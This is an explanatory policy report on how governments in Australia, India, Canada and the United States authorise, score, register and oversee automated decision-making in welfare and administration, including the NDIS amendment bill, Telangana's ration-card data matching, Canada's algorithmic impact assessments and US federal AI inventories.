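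The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment for people with permanent and significant disability. In 2026 the government proposed a large amending bill. It kept most of the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). The government justified the bill's provisions on automation separately, by the volume of claims. The agency that runs the scheme handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many of them already by computer. The government argues in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) that staff could not process that many by hand. The bill would give the existing automated processing a clear legal basis.

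It also went further than any earlier Australian law, as far as Brennan and colleagues know, by expressly allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Forming a state of mind can be trivial. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if its chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim arrived in time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but software can determine whether the claim was on time by comparing two dates.

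The chief executive must first set out the rules for any such decision in a public document called a "standard operating procedure instrument". It lists the sets of circumstances that always lead to a yes and those that always lead to a no, and any other case goes to an official. The chief executive has to be satisfied that a computer can establish each circumstance objectively. In the department's example, the software could immediately approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

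On this description, the software would exercise very little judgement, because the chief executive would already have decided how to treat a whole class of cases. A person who matches a listed circumstance gets the listed answer, even if something else about their life would have led an official to decide differently. That is tolerable when the answer favours the person. Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person, and would keep refusals for human officials. The government, however, intends to automate some refusals, such as those of claims that exceed the funding in a person's plan.

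Critics object mainly to how far the power could spread. The bill listed four sections of the scheme's law, three existing and one new, mostly about payments, but let the minister add any other provision by legislative instrument. For decisions that involve judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that adding them is "appropriate". Parliament can veto the minister's instrument but not the chief executive's operating procedure. The government replies that it left provisions off the list because the work on them was unfinished, and that it will add them only when it is done. Brennan and colleagues conclude instead that the government should not have the power to use a system until it can show that the system works. Their argument is stronger, although the requirement of objective circumstances would apply to anything the minister adds. That requirement is weakened because the chief executive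 decides whether the agency's own rules meet it.

The other dispute is over how wrong computer decisions are corrected. The chief executive can replace them but cannot delegate that power. The department presents this as the highest level of accountability. With hundreds of thousands of claims a day, it looks more like a bottleneck. The submission also points out that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request for correction.

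According to the memorandum, a computer's decision counts as the chief executive's own, and people keep whatever review rights they would have had against a human decision. Weisenberger (2026) was among the critics who overstated the effect on appeals, writing in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill removed the right of appeal. Brennan and colleagues raised the narrower problem that the existing act forbids chief executives to review decisions they were involved in making, which might have blocked internal review of everything the software did. The text described in the memorandum removes that restriction for automated decisions.

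The planned rules for assessing what support people need pose a more serious threat to appeals. Staff would interview the person with a tool named I-CAN, which would generate a budget. They could no longer amend that budget, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The government proposed to treat the assessment as an input to the plan, not a reviewable decision, so a tribunal could order another assessment but not change the plan. I-CAN is plainly an automated system under the definition in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, which includes software that makes an interim assessment leading to a final decision. The agency has said that it is "not an automated system" because trained assessors conduct the interviews. The government did not list the new planning process for automation in the bill, and the process does not begin until April 2027.

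### What passed in August

The lower house amended the bill on 1 July. According to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the chief executive must publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the changes in 2029. Seven days leaves little time to change an arrangement before it starts. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting. The lower house agreed the next day, and the Governor-General signed it on 20 August.

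The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no Senate amendments about automation, so the automation provisions probably became law in their July form. One change does address practices like those used in Robodebt, by requiring the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. People who lack a record in the required format can offer other evidence.

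A decision is not invalid merely because the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to keep the software within the law, or because the agency failed to tell the person that a computer made the decision. The department's reason is that doubt over thousands of daily payments would harm the people who depend on them. Courts can still strike down a decision that the act does not permit, so someone in Deanna Amato's position could still win. She would have to show that the decision in her case was unlawful, and proof that the software was carelessly tested would not be enough.

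On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach for all federal bodies. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally forbid automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, much as German law does for fully automated decisions. Agencies would also have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. Bills from independents rarely become law without the government's support.

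## India: data matching and lost food rations in Telangana

A ban on automating discretionary judgements still allows software to decide questions of fact, such as whether a family owns a car. In Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, some poor families have lost subsidised food because software wrongly recorded them as car owners. The system, Samagra Vedika, combines state departments' records on each resident into one profile, but it sometimes merges the records of two different people.

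India promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. In Telangana, a family qualifies for a ration card (officially a "food security card") if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year (about US$1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a town, owns no four-wheeled vehicle or business such as a shop, and has no member with a regular job. The card goes to the oldest woman in the family. Officials used to check these conditions by visiting homes and inspecting documents. From 2016 they also had to consult Samagra Vedika, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), which reports on a year-long investigation with Al Jazeera.

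### How the software joins records

Many of the state's databases have only names and addresses in common, and clerks have spelled these in different ways, so requiring identical spellings would miss many genuine matches. Telangana therefore bought "entity resolution" software from a private company, Posidex Technologies, to work out which records refer to the same person or household. Amnesty International (2024) describes how such software usually works, but the exact design of Telangana's version is secret.

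The software first cleans the data and sorts it into blocks of records that look alike. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so the software discards pairs that cannot match and compares records only within each block.

Next it compares the records in each group two at a time. It measures how similar the names and addresses are, as well as the dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names where the databases include them. A machine-learning model uses these similarities to score how likely the two records are to belong to the same person. A pair that scores above a set threshold counts as a match. Finally, the software clusters matching records into a single profile.

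The software checks eligibility only after it has built the applicant's profile. If the profile lists a car, the software tags the applicant as ineligible. Samagra Vedika uses machine learning to work out which records belong to which person, whereas the Dutch childcare model estimated how likely a claim was to be wrong. When Samagra Vedika matches a record to the wrong person, an ordinary eligibility rule is applied to false information.

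In 2021, officials in Telangana refused a ration card to Bismillah Bee's family because data-matching software had confused her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in Hyderabad, the state capital, with 12 relatives.

The two men's actual scores are not public, but invented numbers show how the mistake could arise. Suppose the name counts for 60% of the score and the address for 40%. The names are 0.8 alike, and the addresses, in the same crowded part of the city, are 0.7 alike. The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. If the threshold is 0.75, the system wrongly matches Syed Ali to the car owner. A threshold of 0.80 would prevent this match, but it would also miss a real car owner whose two records score only 0.78 because a clerk misspelled his name, and he would keep a card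 he has no right to.

The choice of threshold determines whether the system more often flags eligible claimants or misses ineligible ones, and these mistakes harm different people. Amnesty International argues that the state has a reason to set the threshold low, because the system has to find enough ineligible claimants to appear worth its cost. It points out that Telangana's presentation to the World Bank put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later. That order is only weak evidence of how the engineers set the threshold, which Amnesty has not seen.

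### What the state claimed

Telangana justified the system as a way to save money and reduce corruption. India spends about 13% of its national income on welfare, and people have long complained of "leakage", in which corrupt officials divert subsidies or claimants lie about their circumstances. Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, makes it harder to claim under a false identity but does not show whether the claimant is poor. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in the state's IT department, told the investigators that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious argument, since officials who visit homes can ask for bribes.

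The results that the state and the company cite are much less convincing. Posidex says on its website that the system can save a state "a few hundred crores every year", or several billion rupees. The state government at first described everyone it had removed as fraudulent and said that removing them had saved large sums. But savings calculated this way include the food that eligible families did not get.

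The accuracy claims measure different things. In a 2019 speech reported by The Reporters' Collective (2020), Ranjan said that he could produce a person's "entire digital footprint" from a name with about 96% accuracy. The government also said that it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and had corrected most of those errors. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan put the system's efficiency at filtering out spurious applications at up to 95%, compared with 84% before. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many genuine applications the software rejects. Ranjan said that departments had checked samples in various places and found very high accuracy, but neither the state nor Posidex has published data that could verify this.

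### The cancelled cards

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. These figures include cancellations and rejections for any reason and start two years before the food scheme began using the Samagra Vedika software, so they don't show how many people the software harmed.

Some families learned at the ration shop that their cards had been cancelled. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, described a family of six whose card dated from 2006. In 2019 the ration dealer's machine rejected all their fingerprints, and the dealer eventually told them that the card had been cancelled. During the Covid lockdown they lived on food handed out in their neighbourhood.

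S Q Masood, an activist with the Hyderabad charity ASEEM, went to court on behalf of the excluded families. The Telangana High Court rejected his case in March 2021 because the lockdown was over. He appealed, and on 27 April 2022 two Supreme Court of India judges disagreed with the High Court in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022). At the hearing, they told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022, *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*). According to NewsMeter's *Ration cards cancellation*, the order required the state to make field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, and to deal quickly with complaints from cardholders. Masood's lawyer had argued that a computer algorithm cancelled the cards, but the order addressed the missing checks and not the software.

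The best-known error figure comes from this re-verification. The state received 491,899 applications and had processed 205,734 of them by July 2022. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. If it approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

That 7.5% is not the software's error rate, because it covers only people who applied, roughly a quarter of the total, although the court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards. Applicants were probably more likely to be eligible than those who did not apply, which would make the rate for all cancellations lower. But the rate could also be higher, because some eligible families may never have heard of the re-check and officials could wrongly refuse a family a second time. Some of the approved families may have lost their cards because of data errors or one of the other 17 criteria that the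 state said it used, and a few may have become eligible only later. The figure does show that the state's own officials reversed more than 15,000 exclusions.

Ranjan nevertheless told South First in January 2024 that Al Jazeera had found "a single case" of a genuine applicant left out. The court petition lists about ten wrongful exclusions, and the reporters visited three of the families and confirmed that the software had tagged them wrongly. Masood, by contrast, overstated the evidence of failure. He said about a million people had applied again and that this proved the technology had failed, but reapplying does not show that a family is eligible.

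### Who could check the system

Officials were the first safeguard. They had to give reasons and evidence to reject the software's result but not to accept it, which gave busy officials a reason to agree. When Bismillah Bee traced the car's registration number to its real owner, officials admitted the mistake but still refused her, saying her family's income was too high. The investigators found that this was untrue. The burden of proof had moved to her, as it had to the people who received Robodebt letters. In January 2024, more than seven years after her first card was cancelled, she was still waiting for a new one.

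Maher Bee's individual court case helped her only a little. The system had recorded a car for her family, although her husband has a leg paralysed by polio and cannot drive. In November 2023 the High Court declared her eligible for a ration card, but she had to wait until the state next issued new ones.

Journalists used the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law, to request the source code and data formats. The IT department refused because the company had "rights over" them. Under the act, an authority can withhold trade secrets but must consider whether a larger public interest justifies disclosure. Amnesty found that the department had not done so. Information requests did reveal much about how the state organised its data, but not how the software worked. In December 2025 The Wire, an Indian news site, reported on 659 pages of internal letters from 2016 to 2023.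 They show the state merging data from more than 30 departments, including electricity bills and voter IDs, into a "Golden Record" for every resident. In a 2017 letter, Hyderabad's police commissioner asked for access to the database.

Amnesty tried to get round the secrecy by testing EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product behind Samagra Vedika. Its researchers planned to submit invented records with known duplicates, vary them and see what the software matched. That would have shown how often it merged different people's records, whether it gave consistent answers and whether it wrongly excluded some groups more than others. They gave up after a year because the software cost too much. Even a completed test would have left some doubt, because Telangana may use different settings and certainly uses messier data. Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's findings and refused the investigators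 an interview.

### What the law asks of the state

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 leaves considerable room for systems like this one. A public body may process personal data to provide a subsidy or benefit without new consent if the person consented earlier to such use, or if the data comes from a government database that the central government has notified for the purpose. Public bodies do not have to erase data they no longer need. The central government can also exempt any state body it names from the whole act on grounds such as security and public order, which matters when the police want access to welfare data.

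People keep a right to have their data corrected when the state uses it to make a decision about them. The rules issued in November 2025 also require public bodies that pay benefits to use only the data they need, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate and give people a contact for questions. As first published, the rules delayed these duties for 18 months. Neither the act nor the rules gives anyone a right to an explanation of an automated decision, so a family could correct a wrong car record only after finding out that it existed. The act also narrowed the Right to Information Act by removing the public-interest test from that law's exemption for personal information, although a general public-interest override remains. This change will probably make it harder for journalists to obtain lists of people whose cards were cancelled.

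The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the IT ministry published the same month, recommend that organisations keep people in control of AI, treat them fairly, take responsibility for results and build systems that users can understand. They also encourage channels for complaints. Telangana would have to change a lot to meet those principles, but the guidelines are voluntary.

### A new government and a larger profile

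While in opposition, the Congress party demanded a white paper on Samagra Vedika's data and algorithms, according to The News Minute's *Congress accuses TRS govt of violating privacy of citizens through Samagra Vedika* (2019). It won power in Telangana in December 2023, and the following month its government invited applications for new ration cards and used the same system to check them.

In 2026 the Congress chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a "Unified Card" that would show every benefit a person receives. Deccan Herald's *Telangana plans AI-powered Unified Card to track welfare benefits across departments* reports that he wanted an AI-based profile of each resident, drawing on health data and a caste survey, partly to "eliminate human interface". The New Indian Express' *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy directs officials to roll out 'unified welfare card'* says he asked officials only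 to "minimise" it. The difference matters to people like Bismillah Bee, who thought an official visiting her home would have seen that she had no car.

In South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026), ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that only a law passed by the legislature could authorise such a profile. They want an audit of Samagra Vedika, human review before any refusal and full compliance with the Supreme Court's four-year-old order. They also say that the use of these databases spreads from welfare to policing and political surveillance. The police commissioner's letter supports the claim about policing. They also cite the phone-tapping scandal, in which police allege that intelligence officers under the previous government targeted Reddy himself, but this is weaker evidence because The Wire treats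 it as separate from the welfare database.

Reddy's own example of how the card could be used was sending each death certificate straight to the pensions database. The Reporters' Collective found a case that shows the risk in Haryana, in northern India, where thousands of living people lost their pensions because the state's family database listed them as dead. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes the same failure. Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Jammu and Kashmir have similar family or resident databases, and in April 2026 a national summit worked on a plan for all states to harmonise their administrative data, according to the statistics ministry (MoSPI, 2026). Consistent records would make some false matches less likely, but they would also spread a wrongly recorded death to more departments, faster.

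In August 2026, Reddy launched new ration cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). The total does not show how many of the families who lost their cards after 2016 are included.

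## Canada: scoring the impact of a system before it is used

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to estimate the harm a system could do before they use it on anyone, and to publish the estimate as a score. Jane Philpott launched the directive in March 2019, when she was the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), its purpose is to have departments use AI transparently and accountably to improve programmes. Departments have had to comply since April 2020.

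### Which bodies and decisions it covers

The directive is an instruction to the administration, not an act of parliament. It binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, is exempt because of the statute that governs it. The directive also does not cover provincial governments, which run welfare, so a Canadian version of Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably not need a federal assessment.

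In those institutions, the directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a benefit, admitting a person to Canada or opening an investigation into their conduct. It covers software that contributes to such a decision at any point, even if the software only writes a summary for the officer who decides, whereas German law mostly regulates the final act. A Canadian department could not avoid an assessment by pointing out, as the Dutch benefits department could have done, that a member of staff reviewed every flagged claim.

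Rules-based software also counts if it replaces or assists judgement. Software that only does a calculation, or applies a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18, does not. Robodebt ought to have counted, because its averaging replaced staff who used to investigate each mismatch. But the department would have decided this itself. It could have called averaging a calculation, and since it misread its own legislation, it might have misread the directive too.

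The directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them. It also exempts tests that do not affect real people, but a pilot that contributes to real decisions must comply. National security systems fall outside the directive, though the government asks departments to follow as much of it as secrecy allows. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a central review board for an exception.

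### Breaches and the 2025 revision

The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. It sets no fixed penalty and does not invalidate a decision when a department skips a step. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive creates no new route of appeal. Enforcement therefore rests with ministers of the same government, whereas the Dutch tax authority answered to an independent regulator that could fine it.

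The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the board's administrative arm, issued a revised directive on 24 June 2025. The secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes in general terms, as more transparency about systems and their impacts, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every occasion on which an official overrode the software, and to use those records to correct problems. Before launch, a senior official would have to send the secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective. The draft also deleted the duty to release source code that the government owns and the section on consequences for breach. The final text may differ on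 any of these points. The secretariat's current guidance refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 version had one, which suggests that the summary requirement was kept.

### How the score works

A project team fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The department publishes the second result. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions in six areas. The last column of this table gives invented scores for an imaginary system that assesses applications for a training grant.

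| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether its results can be explained, whether it goes on learning in use | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 8 |
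| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how reversible they are | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 93 |

Another 41 questions concern mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for data quality, fair procedure and privacy. The tool deducts 15% from a project's raw impact score only if the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more). The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

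Suppose the team behind the training grant earns 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum. The score stays at 93, which is 55% of 169, and the system is at Level III. With one more mitigation point, the score falls to 93 × 0.85 = 79, or 47%, and the system drops to Level II. This matters to applicants because an official must make the final decision at Level III, while the software may decide alone at Level II. Yet the extra point could come from a better privacy safeguard, which would not help an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses.

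The 15% limit does stop departments from using mitigation to move a very dangerous system to a lower level. A system that scores 90% before mitigation still scores 76.5% afterward and stays at Level IV. The sharp threshold is harder to defend, since a team with 61 mitigation points gets the same treatment as a team with none.

The instructions for unknown answers are worse, because a team that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer. The second assessment should fill many of these gaps, but only if someone has found the answers by then.

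The level sets the department's duties. These are the main ones in the April 2023 version:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | As for Level III |
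| Explanation | Published explanation of common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person intervenes during the process and makes the final decision | As for Level III |

Experts can come from government, universities, campaign groups or a contractor, and the department must publish at least a summary of their review. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system.

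The 2024 draft would have raised the minimum requirements. People would have received notice even at Level I, and every department would have had to publish how its system works, what criteria it applies and what any audits found. Anyone refused a benefit by a system at Level II or above would have learned the main factors in the decision, such as the weights in a score, and how officials used the result.

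### A published assessment: employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for unemployment benefits, uses a machine-learning model to sort files due for recalculation. The model identifies cases that a recalculation would not change, so that officers can spend their time on the others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model show a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I.

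The department made this assessment before the 2025 revision. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allowed up to 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. If the department used that version, the model scored 24% for risk and earned 63% of the mitigation points, too few for a deduction. Scores from different versions are hard to compare because the questions and points have changed. The secretariat's team calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American privacy research group.

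Level I is defensible for this model because it does not refuse any claims and its mistakes can be corrected. An officer recalculates the benefit if the person asks about their file, and a separate branch reviews problems that claimants have not declared.

The weak point is that people have to ask. If the model wrongly predicts that a recalculation would change nothing, the person may keep receiving too little. They get no refusal letter, and at Level I no notice that software sorted their file, so they have no particular reason to contact anyone. The total of 30 also doesn't measure how often the model makes this mistake or how much money it costs people. About three more points would have put the model at Level II, where the department would have had to notify claimants and get an outside opinion.

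The same problem would be more serious in immigration. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the matters at stake include whether immigrants and refugees can work legally and whether people must separate from their spouses or children. Under the government's guidance, the directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria a machine has defined. Such a system would score points for its effect on people's rights. But if an officer decides every case, the department meets the requirement for human involvement even at Level III, and the score cannot show how much the sorting influences the officer.

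### The federal AI Register

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that people consulted on the directive in 2022 asked for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight and better assessments. The government published the register in November 2025. It is Canada's counterpart to the US government's inventory and describes 409 systems in 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies.

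According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), the government presented the register mainly as a way to make the public service more efficient, by reducing duplicated work between departments and helping them see where to save effort. The Dutch register's stated aim is to let citizens and supervisors check the government. These aims call for different information. An official looking for a translation tool to reuse needs to know who built it, whereas a person flagged by a system needs to know what an officer did with the flag.

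The register and the directive also cover different things. The register includes a fraud-detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive, and many tools for searching, drafting and transcribing that make no decision about anyone and need no assessment. Das and colleagues cite researchers at Western University in Ontario who found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, so the figure doesn't measure non-compliance, but it does show how little outsiders can learn from the assessments so far.

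### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Toronto, studied all 409 entries using a framework called ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector), which covers three aspects of a government system. The first is the algorithm, including its data, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its results are. The second is the bureaucratic process, including the available staff and money, the procedures and training, and the law. The third is human discretion, including officials' expertise, their value judgements and the rules of thumb they use when time is short.

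One researcher sorted the descriptions into these categories and then refined the scheme with the other three researchers. They did not measure how often they would have agreed working separately, so their simple counts are firmer evidence than their interpretations of the departments' wording.

Of the systems counted, 44% were in development and 39% were in use. Departments built 43% themselves and got 38% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 21% used personal information, and the data used was not specified for 24%.

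Government employees are the main users of 86% of the systems, but a system used by employees can still affect the public. Border agency officers, for example, use Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

The entry for Fuzzy Search gives almost no detail on how officers handle a flag. They may be free to ignore it, or it may trigger a compulsory check. Other entries in the register state that a person makes the final decision, but few explain the practical side of human oversight, including how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise a mistake.

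Departments also describe uncertainty inconsistently. Some call a system a pilot or an experiment. Others stress its accuracy and reliability even where errors are likely, as with a tool that uses computer vision to check identity documents. A third group mentions no risks or limitations, although many of these systems classify or summarise documents and will sometimes make mistakes.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people might want to contest. They may be reading too much into some omissions. The fields they list cover capabilities, data, vendors and results, but not training, error rates or review by officers, so a department could fill in every field honestly and still leave these things out. That would be a fault in the form rather than the departments. The study also does not show that officers are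 untrained, because the researchers examined only the register's descriptions. The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

The clearest gap in the register is Chinook, software that the immigration department has used in processing visa, study permit and work permit applications. Researchers and others have raised concerns about it for years, but no entry has its name. It may be listed under another name, or the department may not regard it as AI. The directive covers rules-based software that assists judgement, but a register of AI can leave such software out. Applicants cannot find out from the register how Chinook affected their case, and would depend on the department having assessed it.

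## The United States: the federal list of AI uses

American federal agencies have to publish a list of the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, combines these lists into one file, and the 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. Each entry contains an agency's answers to a questionnaire about one use of AI. OMB has published files for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so outsiders can compare what an agency wrote about the same system in different years.

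### How the list became compulsory

Donald Trump created the duty to inventory federal AI uses in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960. It covers uses that are neither classified nor sensitive, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). Congress later wrote the inventory into a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, so a president can't end the duty just by withdrawing the order.

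Many of the early lists were missing, incomplete or inaccurate. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 which found that roughly half or more of the agencies had not published a list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories that year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. In a separate audit, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) check the accuracy of its offices' submissions. DHS agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026.

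### From two sensitive classes to one

In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It defined two classes of sensitive uses, both involving AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions. AI was "rights-impacting" if those decisions significantly affected people's rights or access to critical services, and "safety-impacting" if they affected human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to both classes or, as Alder (2024) reported, request an extension.

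The second Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, signed by OMB's director (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). It merged the two classes into one, "high-impact" AI. The merger lost little, because most sensitive uses that researchers could trace from 2024 to 2025 had belonged to both classes. A use still qualifies if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

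The memorandum lists 15 categories that officials must presume to be high-impact, including risk assessments of immigrants, fraud detection in government services and the screening of job applicants. An official can decide that a particular tool in one of these categories is not high-impact, but must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt a tool.

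Before launching a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and, "when appropriate", an appeal. Users and the public must have a way to give feedback. Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the assessment.

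The chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system if applying the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses.

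Rules-based software does not count as AI under the memorandum, so a system like Australia's Robodebt would not need an entry on the list or an impact assessment.

### What each administration wanted

The Biden administration presented the rules as a response to the risks of AI, but it also promised results. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), then chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote that AI helped the department stop fentanyl trafficking, counter child sexual exploitation and protect critical infrastructure. He cited the inventory as evidence that DHS was exceeding the government's transparency standards.

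The Trump administration's main argument is speed. Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", give taxpayers good value and buy American AI, as part of a policy of global AI dominance. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, chief AI officers should be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy. The same officers approve waivers and keep the inventory, so they are now expected to promote the systems they check.

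The safeguards changed less than the arguments did. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the new memorandum kept a significant number of the earlier safeguards. But agencies no longer have to tell OMB how they notify people about AI, whether people can opt out, or what they have done about unequal results between demographic groups.

### Three lists compared

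In November 2026 Das and colleagues published the first study to follow entries through all three editions of the list. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries that came from the same agency and had identical or nearly identical titles, which gave them 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025.

They scored the remaining pairs from 0 to 1, weighting the title 0.72, the description 0.20 and the bureau name 0.08. For example, the Climate Change Assessment Tool of 2024 and the DHS Asset Assessment Tool of 2025 scored 0.51 for their titles and 0.18 for their descriptions. These contribute 0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.40, and the bureau names bring the total to 0.48, just enough for a manual check. Dipto Das, the first author, rejected this pair and accepted 170 of the 186 he checked. Telangana's welfare software joins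 records in a similar way.

The researchers matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists, or 62% of the 2024 entries. An unmatched entry may be a new system or an old one with a new name, so their findings on how entries changed apply only to the matched uses.

The list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies adopted more AI during this period, but they also reported it more fully, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Not all 3,611 systems are in use. Of the matched uses, 579 were in operation in 2025 and 258 had been retired. Most of the others were pilots or still in development.

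The list also leaves out some of the most widely used AI. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial products to a separate file, in which each agency says only whether it uses them for tasks such as summarising reports. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not show what data they give Copilot or who checks the results.

The questionnaire had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. OMB removed questions about computing resources, whether documentation of a system was available for review, and whether a system could act without direct human involvement. It added questions on operator training and fail-safes. Agencies left fewer answers blank. For example, in 2024 they did not state who developed the system in about a fifth of the entries where this was required, compared with under 3% in 2025.

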